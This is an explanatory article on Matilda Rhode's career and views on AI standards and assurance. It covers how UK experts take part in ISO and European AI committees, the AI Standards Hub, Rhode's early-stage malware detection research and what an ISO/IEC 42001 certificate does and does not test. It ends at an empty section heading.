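# Matilda Rhode on AI standards, assurance and UK participation in standards bodies

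## Rhode's career and how the UK takes part in AI standards

Matilda Rhode is a cyber security specialist who earned a doctorate in malware detection, led an innovation team at the aircraft maker Airbus and then became sector lead for AI and cyber security at the British Standards Institution (BSI). As the UK's national standards body, BSI represents the country in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). While at BSI, Rhode spoke and wrote about who drafts AI standards and what governments can expect of them, sometimes on behalf of the AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative that helps people find, use and contribute to AI standards.

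A standard, in this sense, is a published, voluntary statement of good practice that a committee of experts writes and agrees by consensus. It might define terms, describe how to test a classifier, or set out how a company should manage the risks of its AI. Much of the value of standards lies in assurance, which means producing evidence, through testing, audit or certification, that a system or an organisation meets stated criteria. The UK government cares about having British experts on the committees because whoever writes a standard has a large say in the criteria auditors use.

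### From Cardiff to BSI

Rhode began a doctorate at Cardiff University in 2015 under Pete Burnap, a cyber security professor whose secondment to Airbus had brought the university and the company together. CyBOK's short profile, *Matilda Rhode*, also lists a first degree in social science. By December 2022 Rhode was Head of Cyber Innovation and Scouting at Airbus and had spoken at the launch of a joint research centre. Cardiff University's *Celebrating Excellence in Human Centric Cybersecurity* (2022) prints extracts from the speech.

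Rhode recalled that the partnership had started with automated attack detection, where the makers of heavily advertised products were reporting fantastic results. The researchers tested the methods on Airbus's own data and found a "quite big disconnect" from those claims. Rhode's advice was "beware what you buy!" Rhode gave no figures, but the anecdote shows that Rhode's interest in independent evidence came from a customer's experience of products that did less than their makers promised. Airbus and Cardiff were also studying how to certify AI in safety-critical systems, which Rhode called a huge challenge partly because "certification doesn't exist yet".

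Rhode probably moved from Airbus to BSI in the summer of 2023. Rhode's guide to AI for security for the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a free reference work on the foundations of the field, came out in July 2023 with Airbus as the author's affiliation. Rhode then used the BSI title in *AI for Security Topic Guide*, a slide deck about that work, on 18 September 2023. Because an affiliation can become outdated while a text is in production, the move can only be firmly placed between December 2022 and mid-September 2023. Rhode was therefore still at Airbus when the AI Standards Hub opened in October 2022, and came to it later as a spokesperson.

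Rhode still held the BSI post a year later, when CyBOK published the interview *Accessible, authoritative and reliable* (2024) on 19 September 2024. By then Rhode also sat on CyBOK's executive board, with the task of getting industry to use the material. In the interview, Rhode raised the problem that employers often filter job applicants by professional certificates, which Rhode thought a poor guide to a person's experience. It would be a stretch to apply this remark about people to the certification of organisations, but Rhode's employer does sell certification. That November, Rashid (2024) named Rhode in *Foundations and Resources for the Community* as one of five founding directors of the company intended to sustain CyBOK beyond summer 2026.

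Rhode had left BSI by July 2025 and, according to the CyBOK profile, is now Security Vulnerability Manager at Dŵr Cymru Welsh Water. The AI Standards Hub now lists Laura Bishop, a psychologist who studies human vulnerability to cyber attacks, as BSI's AI and cyber security sector lead.

### How an international AI standard comes about

Most AI standards that reach British users begin in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a committee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. ISO dates the committee's creation to 2017, and the American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. ISO has one member per country, as AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* explains, so a British engineer cannot join the committee directly and must take part through BSI's AI committee, ART/1.

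ART/1 is a mirror committee: it follows the work of SC 42 and forms the UK's position on it. Gavin Jones, who manages AI standards development at BSI, told Martin Cooper of BCS, the professional body for computing, that ART/1 had around 150 experts. Jones named Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the law firm DLA Piper and the government's National Cyber Security Centre among their employers, along with more than 40 small and medium-sized firms. (Who is missing from such committees was a theme of Rhode's 2023 talk.)

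A new standard starts as a proposal. According to ISO, the national bodies on the committee have three months to vote on it. A simple majority of the participating members must approve, and at least five of them must actively support the project and nominate experts to work on it.

The nominated experts then form a working group and write the text, which Jones says can take nine months or more. The group behind ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, included 17 experts from ART/1 and more than 80 from other countries. Once a working group has a draft, anyone may comment on it for two months. ART/1 reviews the British comments and agrees on a single national position, and delegates chosen from its members take that position to the international meetings. The national bodies then vote on the revised draft over another two months, during which only editorial comments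 are allowed. After a final edit, each national body publishes the standard.

The stages Jones described add up to a minimum of a little over a year, but ISO/IEC 42001 took much longer. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study of the case for the standard in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. BSI published the British edition on 18 December 2023, 38 months after the plan was approved and more than four years after the advisory group was set up.

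In the 2024 interview, Rhode was fairly relaxed about whether such a slow process can keep up with AI. Rhode argued that new technology takes a while to become established in society, that people who write standards consider how often their advice needs updating, and that the same patterns recur in cyber security, so "things aren't always moving as fast as they might seem". The argument has some force for a standard like 42001, which deals with how an organisation sets policy and checks itself and depends little on which kind of model it runs. It is harder to accept for guidance tied to a particular technology. ART/1's work programme, published in BSI's *ART/1*, includes a document on addressing risks in generative AI systems. BSI dates the start of its drafting to 8 June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's public release.

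The same programme listed 110 projects in progress and 45 published documents in June 2026. It also listed the 2023 British edition of ISO/IEC 42001 as withdrawn from 25 March 2026, with no reason given.

BSI is presumed to adopt ISO and IEC standards as British Standards unless it has strong reasons not to. BSI's *How are standards made?* states that it must adopt all European standards and withdraw any British Standard that conflicts with them. This matters for AI because Europe has its own AI committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which may adopt SC 42's standards or write new ones. The German standards body DIN describes JTC 21's remit as serving European needs and underpinning "primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values".

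Although the UK is outside the EU, BSI remains a member of the European standards bodies, so standards that JTC 21 writes with EU law in mind become British Standards too. They stay voluntary in the UK, but BSI will have to publish them whether or not British experts helped write them. This gives ART/1 a good practical reason to mirror JTC 21 as well as SC 42.

Individuals also have influence, since each working group has a convener and each project an editor. At its October 2020 meeting, SC 42 reappointed editors for eleven projects, and three British experts held four of those posts. In November 2024, both conveners of the joint working group that SC 42 shares with ISO and IEC's software engineering committee were British. These are respectable numbers for one country among the 38 that Jones counted as participating members, though holding these posts does not amount to deciding the content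 of the standards.

A sector lead does none of this work. Committee experts write the text and BSI's standards managers run the committees; Jones described finding UK experts, scanning the market for gaps, speaking at events and promoting the finished standards. The best available guide to Rhode's old job is the Hub's entry for BSI's healthcare sector lead, who "drives the growth and strategic direction of the healthcare portfolio". If the AI post is similar, its holder oversees a whole body of standards and makes the case for it to industry and government. Rhode's statements from the BSI years are therefore those of a well-informed advocate, who knew the system from inside and had earlier tested AI products for a sceptical buyer, but whose job was to see standards used.

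### The AI Standards Hub

ART/1 is open to new members, but an outsider has to know that it exists, understand the procedure and find the time. The government set up the Hub largely to deal with these obstacles. It announced a pilot on 12 January 2022, in *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, as part of its National AI Strategy. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, would lead the pilot in partnership with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the UK's measurement standards. The culture and digital department and the Office for AI backed it, a role later taken over by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

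The AI Standards Hub opened on 12 October 2022. *Launch of the AI Standards Hub* (Smith, 2022) describes its four lines of work. The "observatory" consists of searchable databases of standards and policy documents, and the community work covers forums and events. The training covers how standards are made and what they contain, while the research examines gaps and the place of standards in AI governance. The Hub puts special weight on groups that rarely take part, including small firms and civil society.

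DSIT commissioned an outside review of the AI Standards Hub's six-month pilot, which ran to March 2023 on about £1.3 million of government seed money. *AI Standards Hub Pilot Evaluation Report* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) judged the pilot "widely successful". The Hub's database had grown to 346 standards, 869 people had opened accounts, and three forums for regulators had drawn 71 participants from 25 bodies. The pilot came closest to its real purpose when BSI used the Hub's events to bring newcomers into commenting on drafts through ART/1.

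Most of those figures measure reach, and the evidence on influence is thin. Two-thirds of survey respondents agreed that the Hub was already helping the UK gain an internationally recognised voice. But only 29 people, about 3% of account holders, answered the survey, and Taylor and colleagues warned that disengaged users were less likely to reply. Visitors clicked through to draft standards on BSI's website 793 times, but that is weak evidence of how many then sent in a comment. The partners said they would like to measure any rise in UK participation. Funding was also a worry, and the partners found it hard to plan beyond six months. DSIT wanted them to find other funders and take full ownership.

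The Hub continued after its pilot, and its leadership changed in 2026. In March the partners announced that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) was joining. UKAS is responsible for accreditation in the UK, which means checking the auditors who certify that organisations meet a standard. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported that BSI had recently become the first body UKAS accredited to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Later in the year the AI Standards Hub announced that NPL and BSI would take over the lead, and that the Turing would step back as it turned to a new mission on AI for national resilience.

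The new line-up shifts the Hub's focus towards measurement, certification and accreditation. That could suit companies that want to know which standard to follow and how to prove they follow it. The Turing had contributed research on AI's effects on society, and it is not obvious which remaining partner would do so now, or which would press hardest for civil society's place on the committees. BSI hosts the committee that forms the UK position on AI standards, sells certification against one of those standards, and now co-leads the Hub that encourages their use. The organisation that accredits BSI is also a partner in the Hub. This need not compromise anyone's judgement, but a small firm taking the Hub's advice on certification should know about these connections.

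In *Shaping tomorrow*, the UK's digital standards strategy for 2026 to 2030, DSIT promises to tackle barriers to taking part in standards bodies and names the Hub as one means of support. But on 23 November 2026 the Hub's website still carried a notice that it "will reopen soon".

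## Rhode's malware research and the 2023 guide to AI for security

Before joining BSI, Rhode spent several years building malware detectors and finding out where they failed. The detectors are now outdated, since they ran on Windows 7 and were trained on a few thousand files. The lessons about testing remain more relevant, and many reappear in Rhode's 2023 guide for people who build or buy AI security tools.

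### Catching malware in its first seconds

Antivirus software commonly checks a file's code against a list of signatures, which are features of known malware. This is quick, but it can miss new malware and old malware whose code has been disguised. Behaviour is harder to hide because a program that encrypts a victim's documents, for example, has to use the processor and memory to do it. An analyst can therefore run a suspect file in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and watch what it does. However, researchers typically recorded about five minutes of activity per file, which is too long to keep a user waiting and gives a real attack time to succeed.

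In *Early-Stage Malware Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Rhode, Burnap and Jones tested whether the first few seconds of a program's activity were enough to identify it as malware. They suspected that malware acts quickly because each extra second gives a defender another chance to interrupt it.

Rhode and colleagues ran each file in a sandbox for up to 20 seconds and took ten measurements every second. These were processor use by the system and by the user's programs, memory use, swap use (disk space standing in for memory), packets sent and received, bytes sent and received, the number of running processes and the highest process ID. Most earlier researchers had recorded API calls, the requests that a program makes of the operating system. Rhode and colleagues avoided these partly because attackers can manipulate them, and partly because a model can't interpret a call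 that was missing from its training data, whereas it can still compare a new level of memory use with the levels in that data.

A recurrent neural network suits this kind of data because it carries information forward from one second to the next. Rhode (2021), in *Racing Demons*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives the basic rule:

a(t) = g(W·x(t) + U·a(t−1) + b)

Here x(t) is the set of ten measurements at second t, and a(t−1) is the network's internal state one second earlier. Training sets the constant b and the weights W and U, which control how much the new measurements and the old state count. The function g is fixed and nonlinear. Because the new state depends on the old one, a sudden jump in memory use and steadily high use leave the network in different states, even when the latest reading is the same. The researchers used a variant called a gated recurrent unit, which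 also learns how much of the old state to keep at each step. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold between harmless and malicious.

The data set held 2,345 harmless and 2,286 malicious files. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 60 antivirus engines. A file counted as malicious if at least five engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. Rhode and colleagues trained on files first seen on VirusTotal before 11:15 on 10 October 2017 and tested on files first seen later. They report a test set of 500 files, but the 206 harmless and 316 malicious files they list add up to 522.

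Their best results came from running three networks and taking the highest of the three scores:

| Seconds observed | Accuracy | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5% | 33.5% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 3.4% | 7.8% |
| 9 | 96.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 94.9% | 8.2% | 3.3% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first five seconds, and most of that is a fall in false alarms.

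On the new files, a single recurrent network reached 96% at its best, while the strongest of the other methods, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, reached 93%. In cross-validation, where the researchers repeatedly held back part of the training data as a test, the trees had scored 96% and the network only 88%, so anyone choosing a model on the training data alone would have rejected the network. Rhode and colleagues concluded that the other methods had fitted the training files too closely. That may be only part of the explanation, since four of the weaker methods also did better on the new files than on the old ones, which suggests that the later batch was easier in some way.

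To simulate a new kind of threat, the researchers also removed whole families of malware from the training data. When trained without ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, the network still caught 94% of ransomware samples after one second. When trained without Trojans, which pose as legitimate software, it caught only 11% of them after one second and 70% after three. Trojans made up more than half of the malware, so removing them left the network with much less to learn from. The ransomware result is less impressive than it looks because that test included no harmless files, and in the main test the network wrongly flagged a third of harmless files when given one second of data.

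### Outside the laboratory

A security team reading papers like this one has to decide whether to believe the scores. To address this problem in *LAB to SOC*, Rhode, Tuson and colleagues (2019) trained each model on public samples, then tested it on public samples they had held back and on files from a commercial organisation. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that monitors an organisation's systems.)

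In Rhode's thesis, the model that scored highest on Windows programs in the laboratory was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, trained on every type of data available. Rhode measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The forest's score fell from 0.85 on the public files to 0.73 on the organisation's. A neural network using only machine and network measurements scored 0.81 on both, so it would have served the security team better despite its lower laboratory score.

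The organisation's programs made 57 kinds of API call that did not appear in the public data and that the models could not use, which seems to have been part of the problem. But this was a single organisation, and its Word and Excel samples were too few and too unbalanced to support a firm conclusion.

Another weakness of sandboxes is that malware can stay inactive until the test is over. Rhode, Burnap and Wedgbury (2021), in *Real-Time Malware Process Detection and Automated Process Killing*, therefore moved detection onto a machine in use and let the software shut down any process it classed as malicious. They used 3,604 harmless and 2,792 malicious applications, and ran up to 35 harmless programs alongside a malicious one.

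Mistakes are more serious when a detector can kill processes, because it gets no more data about a process after killing it. A detector that only monitors can correct an early error as more data comes in. The researchers tried reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards and penalties, but the resulting models usually killed every process or none. A random forest that had to raise two alerts before killing a process was much simpler and worked best.

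In the most practical test, the researchers ran 22 fast-acting ransomware samples for 30 seconds each. The ransomware corrupted 19,997 files without a defence and 1,464 with the random forest running, a reduction of about 93%.

On the main test set, the same model killed 88% of malicious processes but also about 18% of harmless ones. (The abstract gives a false-positive rate of 14%, but the body of the paper reports that only 81.53% of harmless processes survived.) Few users would accept that many false positives, and Rhode and colleagues say the method was not ready for real use. The software even killed the program that was passing data out of the virtual machine, so the researchers had to write an exception for it.

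Other settings reduced one kind of error but increased another. With a single decision tree, the ransomware corrupted just three files, but the tree killed about a third of harmless processes in the main test. A model chosen to spare harmless processes killed 2% of them but caught only 8% of the malicious ones.

### Why one score is not enough

*AI for Security* (Rhode, 2023) covers much more than malware, including phishing, network intrusion and the monitoring of staff behaviour. Rhode's main warning is about single scores, which Rhode compares to exam results. A mark of 95% does not show whether a student is better at algebra or geometry, or how hard the exam was. People often compare AI models using scores from different tests, though nobody would rank two students who had sat different exams.

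An invented example shows how badly accuracy can mislead. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 files are malicious. A detector that never flags anything is right about the other 9,900, so it is 99% accurate but useless. A second detector catches 95 of the malicious files and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, which is 198 files. It makes 203 mistakes, so its accuracy is about 98%, lower than the first detector's. The second detector is the better product, but only 95 of its 293 alarms, about a third, are real, and someone has to check the rest.

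If 100 of 10,000 processes were malicious, the 2021 process killer's error rates would mean about 88 correct kills and more than 1,800 wrong ones.

Rhode advises looking at false positives and false negatives separately, and breaking them down by type of attack. A model trained mostly on one common attack may become very good at spotting it but miss rare ones, while its overall score stays high.

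Bad test data can spoil even a full set of scores. Rhode takes three common errors from a survey of security research by Daniel Arp and colleagues:

- **Sampling bias:** the data does not represent the real world, so the model may learn a coincidence. If all the harmless files came from one software library, for instance, a model might simply learn to recognise that library.
- **Data snooping:** poor separation of training and test data gives the model information it could not have had at the time, such as examples of future attacks.
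- **Lab-only evaluation:** the test data comes from the same source and period as the training data.

Rhode's own papers avoided some of these errors better than others. The 2017 study separated its files by date, which guards against snooping, but drew its training and test files from the same kinds of public source. The work with the commercial organisation dealt with the second problem but used cross-validation within the public data, which Rhode advises against in the guide because it can allow snooping. Rhode had already acknowledged this in the thesis, explaining that the experiment was not meant to measure performance over time.

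The guide's remedy is to test on several data sets from different sources and dates, and to leave some types of attack out of training to see whether the model can handle them later. Rhode also recommends settling the test method before building the model, so that developers cannot shape the test around what they hope to find.

### When the data changes

Even a fair test only measures how well a model works at the time of the test. The data a model receives can change over time, which is called concept drift, and this can make its learned rules fail. Concept drift happens in many fields, but in security attackers deliberately cause it by changing their methods once defenders start catching them. In 2017, Rhode and colleagues cited a detector built by Joshua Saxe and Konstantin Berlin that caught 95.2% of malware in an ordinary test. It caught only 67.7% when Saxe and Berlin trained it on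 files from before a certain date and tested it on files that first appeared afterwards.

Antivirus engines also sometimes change their verdict on a file, so a model may have trained on labels that the engines later reversed.

The most reliable way to detect drift is to keep testing the model on new examples that experts have labelled. This is expensive, and Rhode describes cheaper methods, including statistical tests for unusual inputs and models that leave a file unclassified if it differs too much from their training data. All of these methods have drawbacks. A model's confidence score can be high even when it misclassifies an unfamiliar file, and most methods depend on a threshold that someone has to tune by hand for each new problem.

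All this requires people, which matters because vendors sometimes sell AI as a way to reduce staff. Rhode writes that data scientists build, update and evaluate the model, security experts label samples and investigate alerts, and external auditors may need to examine old logs. Someone also has to take over when the model fails, which requires training and a well-designed handover. Rhode notes that most products have some kind of backup for such failures, while few research papers mention one.

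Rhode saw the most reason for caution in automated response. Commercial products in 2023 generally used machine learning to detect attacks but fixed rules to choose a response, because machine learning is less predictable and a wrong response could interrupt a business. The process-killing experiments had given Rhode good reason to take that risk seriously.

### Testing a product you cannot open

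Rhode's slides on the guide include a page of mock sales slogans, among them "Machine learning infused security software". A buyer who meets such a slogan usually cannot inspect the model behind it, because the vendor treats it as valuable intellectual property. In the guide, Rhode suggests ways to test the product from outside:

- Collect and label recent samples from the buyer's own network. The vendor's training data may look quite different, and a product can catch well-known attacks with a simple list.
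- Get an offline copy, stop it from updating, and keep feeding it new samples to see how fast its performance falls.
- Feed it meaningless data, to see what it does with something truly unfamiliar.
- Alter malware that the product already catches, or slow down an attack, and check whether it still raises an alarm.
- Disconnect it from the internet, since many products rely on cloud computing for their analysis.

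The frozen copy is the cleverest of these because frequent updates can hide how quickly a model goes out of date. A customer whose updates stopped for a week would find out while relying on the old model. Rhode also suggests planting marked data in the product and then trying to extract it, to check whether the vendor might leak one customer's information to another. Rhode admits that this is costly.

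These tests assess the whole product, so if it misses an attack, the buyer cannot tell whether the model or a hand-written rule failed. This hardly matters to most buyers, but it does matter to anyone who wants to certify the AI component on its own.

Rhode accepts that many buyers will not manage all this, and suggests they ask the vendor for the full range of error rates and details of the test data. But a small firm with no malware collection or analysts would then be relying on the seller's account of its own product. Rhode had warned about this reliance at Airbus, and it is a strong practical argument for independent assurance.

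The guide appeared while the EU, the United States and Canada were preparing AI laws or standards, and Rhode warned that the methods for complying with them rested on "immature research fields". Privacy was the easiest requirement to demonstrate, because researchers can express some privacy guarantees mathematically. Robustness had no agreed quantitative definition. Techniques for explaining a model's outputs were still developing, and some researchers argued that existing ones could not explain neural networks at all. Rhode expected that companies might have to rework products already on the market. It would also be hard for an auditor to certify that a system is robust before people agree on how to measure robustness.

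### Securing AI, and the question of pace

The guide covers the use of AI for security. Rhode leaves most discussion of how to secure AI systems themselves to a companion guide by Lorenzo Cavallaro and Emiliano De Cristofaro. That subject includes how to stop an attacker from fooling a model or extracting its training data. Rhode told CyBOK in 2024 that the two editorial teams kept in touch while they worked.

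Standards for securing AI have developed quickly since then. In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, whose principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body for telecoms and digital technology, built on the code in EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. JTC 21, the European AI committee, has been drafting a separate standard, prEN 18282, to support the cyber security requirements of the EU's AI Act. Rhode's job at BSI covered both AI and cyber security, but that does not show that Rhode worked on any of these documents.

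Rhode wrote the guide just after ChatGPT's release and worried that it would soon be out of date. In the 2024 interview with CyBOK, Rhode said that ChatGPT had not had "quite the earth-shattering impact" on security products and practices that many people expected. That was a reasonable description of ChatGPT's first two years, but Rhode's broader view that AI moves more slowly than it seems has held up less well.

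In 2023 Rhode described machine learning as limited in identifying what kind of flaw a program contained or suggesting a repair. By 2026 AI models were finding serious flaws in widely used software and working out how to exploit them. Maintainers issued emergency fixes for flaws that researchers had found with AI, and some website operators restricted access because they feared attackers using AI would attack before they could install the fixes.

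Rhode's claim that the same patterns recur in cyber security was better supported. Defenders in 2026 were still patching software, limiting access and watching for intruders, much as they had before ChatGPT. But patching works only if the fix is installed before attackers use the flaw, and AI gives defenders less time.

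## The 2023 talk on who writes AI standards and what ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

A buyer who followed Rhode's guide would have to test a product or take the seller's word for how well it worked. Three months after the guide came out, Rhode argued for voluntary published standards as another basis for trust. Rhode was speaking in Kyoto on the morning of 12 October 2023, at a workshop of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy.

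Staff of the Alan Turing Institute organised the session to present the AI Standards Hub. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023), they had first planned on a different BSI speaker, Sahar Danesh. Rhode gave the opening talk, mainly to explain the standards system to newcomers. The transcript in Digital Watch's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023) misspells Rhode's name as "Matilda Road".

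### The case for a shared standard

Large AI developers had described their internal codes of practice that week, and Rhode started from the observation that each was slightly different. A shared voluntary standard would give developers a common way to show that their products were safe and of good quality. It could also help companies trust their suppliers and win the trust of their own customers. Rhode said the other benefits could include support for environmental targets, technology transfer, products that work together and access to markets.

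The point about suppliers is the most convincing. A company that buys AI from five firms can't easily compare five private codes, and a common standard would spare it from having to. But the standard would have to settle the points on which the codes differ, and ISO/IEC 42001, which Rhode went on to describe, leaves many of them to each company.

In a session about who takes part in standards work, Rhode stressed that volunteers write the standards, rather than BSI or regulators. Rhode asked the early-morning audience whether anyone had worked on a standard, and nobody had. Rhode then showed a slide of committee names and standard numbers as a quiz, and admitted that these can make the field "quite impenetrable" at first.

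An audience member who coordinates the forum's coalition on internet standards questioned the session's focus on official bodies such as ISO. Engineers write many internet standards elsewhere, for example in the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the coalition had found that governments almost never accept these in their policies. If AI standards develop the same way, a consumer group could join an ISO committee and still miss the documents engineers use. Florian Ostmann of the Turing, who chaired the session, agreed that this was important and said the Hub wanted to make those connections.

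### What consensus means

Rhode told the audience that committees work by "two-thirds consensus", which conflates a voting threshold with consensus. A draft needs two-thirds of participating countries' votes in the formal ballot. *Formal AI Standardization*, by two BSI managers, Jones and Tan (2023), quotes the definition of consensus in ISO and IEC's guide. Consensus means general agreement, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest, after a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity.

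The difference matters to small groups because countries cast the votes in ISO, and a start-up or consumer body has no vote of its own. Under the consensus rule, though, it can maintain a serious objection while its national committee or a working group is drafting, and the others are supposed to address it. To do this, it must take part in the meetings, and the others must accept that it represents an important interest.

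### Who is missing from the committees

Rhode said the Hub aimed to help people take part, and left other speakers to describe most of the obstacles. Ostmann named four, drawn from consultations before the Hub opened. People could not easily find out which standards existed or mattered to them, lacked the skills to contribute, and struggled to persuade their employers that the work was worth the time. They also wanted someone to analyse where the gaps and priorities were.

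Those consultations consisted of six roundtables and a survey of more than 300 people, according to an AI Standards Hub launch post. Every group gave a higher rating to the importance of standards than to how much it had thought about them so far. Ostmann singled out civil society, small firms and start-ups as under-represented.

Nikita Bhangu, who led digital standards policy at DSIT, similarly said that most UK technology companies are small or medium-sized and may have no regulatory team or standards expert to send, so large companies often represent industry. Bhangu also said that government is short of experts, with a "very, very small technical team" to cover the field.

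Holly Hamblett of Consumers International, a federation of about 200 consumer groups, said from the audience that industry experts dominate the process, that consumer groups are often unwelcome, and that consumers' interests tend to be an afterthought. Many of these groups handle complaints and test products themselves, so they could bring evidence that a committee of developers lacks. But some know little about AI, and few have money to spare.

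ART/1's membership gives a rough check on these claims. Jones and Tan's chart covers 118 experts. If its percentages follow the order of its labels, the membership was 24% academics and research institutions, 18% large companies, 16% individual experts, 14% small and medium-sized firms, 8% consultancies, 6% government, 4% non-profits, 4% trade and professional bodies, and 6% others.

On that reading, about five members came from non-profits and 21 from large companies, which fits what Ostmann and Hamblett said. About seven came from government. Small firms were less scarce than the speakers implied. If many of the consultancies and individual experts also run small businesses, the total approaches the figure Jones gave BCS, of 40 or more small and medium-sized firms. Academics were the largest group, although the Hub's launch post had called them under-represented too.

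However, a headcount is a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay someone to spend weeks on a draft, while the founder of a start-up may have to read it in the evening.

### Whether training brings in new people

The evaluation of the pilot was the first real chance to find out whether the Hub's approach worked. Taylor and colleagues, of the consultancy Oxford Information Labs, drew on a survey of Hub users, 16 interviews, a questionnaire for DSIT and the Hub's partners, and the partners' own monitoring reports. They assessed five kinds of impact and three aspects of how the partners ran the pilot. The evaluators were independent, but DSIT, which funded the Hub, conducted both the survey and the interviews that supplied much of their data.

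Bhangu told the Kyoto audience that, in early results, 70% of respondents thought the Hub was closing the knowledge gap and motivating them to get more involved. The closest figure in the evaluation is 68%. Of the 25 people who answered that question, 17 supported a statement that the Hub was helping the UK's AI community influence and engage in standards development. The evaluators counted any score from 6 upwards on a scale of 1 to 10 as support. These scores don't show that the 17 felt motivated to join a committee or that they joined one.

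Other figures are just as weak. The evaluation reports that 82.4% of respondents found the Hub a good place to collaborate, but only 29 people took the survey, so that percentage must be 14 out of 17. It also gives two results, 67% and 56%, for the same statement about the UK's voice in standards development, and one of them probably belongs to another question.

The interviews are more useful because they show how training might help. Like Rhode, interviewees called the system "impenetrable". One from civil society complained that standards organisations give newcomers no introduction, only "very boring documents", and thought training let people do more than "just turning up and casting a vote". This benefit is plausible, but only for people who already have a seat on a standards committee.

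Taylor and colleagues don't report how many people joined a committee after using the Hub. ART/1 seems to have grown, from 118 experts in the 2023 slides to about 150 in the figure Jones gave BCS, but ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act also gave companies good reasons to join. BSI could find out fairly easily whether the Hub helped by asking new members why they joined and checking a year later whether they still send comments.

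Training alone probably won't widen participation, because it doesn't address Ostmann's third barrier, the cost of an expert's time. Aurelie Jacquet, who chairs Australia's AI standards committee, told the session that government support lets Australian volunteers from small businesses and non-profits travel to ISO meetings. She said Australia had also worked with other small countries to make the process manageable for delegations that can't attend everything. In the evaluation, the Hub's partners suggested similar help, including travel money and a fellowship for people who take part in drafting. These ideas are more expensive than online courses but seem more likely to change who takes part.

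Another remedy is to give under-represented groups a formal place. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status at JTC 21, the European AI committee, including trade unions, equality bodies and the consumer organisation ANEC. These organisations can comment on drafts, but only countries vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, which is the early involvement Hamblett had asked for.

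But developing standards faster can disadvantage such groups. In October 2025 the European standards bodies decided that an AI standard could skip its final vote if countries backed it at the public enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then leave any comments from that enquiry for the next version. If a consumer group first sees a draft at the enquiry and correctly identifies a flaw, the standard could still be published with that flaw.

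### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a company

Rhode told the Kyoto audience that ISO/IEC 42001 would be "the first international standard published on AI" and described it as a risk management system standard, but neither description was quite right. SC 42 had already published 20 documents, by Jones and Tan's count, including ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which contains definitions that ISO/IEC 42001 relies on. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk, had also come out earlier in 2023.

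ISO/IEC 42001 was new in that it set requirements for a whole management system, so an auditor could certify a company against it. Rhode correctly forecast that it would appear in December or January.

The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Suppose a company sells software like Rhode's experimental process killer, which shut down programs it took for malware. The contents and introduction that ISO (2023) provides in its preview set out what the company would have to do:

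- **Scope and policy:** decide which parts of the business the system covers, write an AI policy and make named people responsible for it.
- **Risk assessment:** work out what could go wrong, such as the software killing harmless programs, and choose how to deal with it.
- **Impact assessment:** consider what a failure would mean for people outside the company, for instance a nurse who loses a patient's record halfway through an entry.
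- **Controls:** put safeguards in place, using the reference list in an annex. Guidance on these controls takes up about half of the standard's 51 pages.
- **Checking:** monitor the results, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review them.
- **Improvement:** correct failures and keep improving the system.

A company that wants a certificate then hires an outside certifier, since ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. The auditor normally reads the company's documents first, then interviews staff and examines records to check that the company follows its own procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

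### What the certificate leaves untested

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an organisation has a system for managing AI and follows it. It is not a test result for any model. ISO describes the standard as a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

In the example, the auditor should ask whether the company had decided how many harmless programs its software could acceptably kill, measured the actual number and acted when it was too high. A company that had never measured the number should have trouble passing, but one that had measured, recorded and accepted it might pass, because the standard sets no maximum error rate. A buyer would still need the product tests in Rhode's guide.

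The certificate's scope may also include only one company in a larger group, so a buyer should check that it covers the team that makes the product.

The two kinds of assurance are easy to confuse. Even Jacquet, who knew the standard well, told the Kyoto session that it "provides for the certification of AI systems". But Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute, on the same panel, treated standards for management systems and for products as separate needs. Some standards do deal with models directly, such as one on ART/1's 2023 list for measuring how well machine-learning classifiers perform, but a company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without using that standard.

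Concept drift can make a test score out of date, so a company that keeps monitoring its model and fixes the problems it finds may be a safer choice than one with a better score from last year. The yearly audit of the management system gives a buyer some reason to believe that the monitoring continues.

It gives less support to Rhode's argument about differing codes. Two certified companies must both have an AI policy, but their policies and the risks they are willing to accept can differ. The standard makes their procedures easier to compare but leaves much of the substance unchanged.

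### Who checks the auditors

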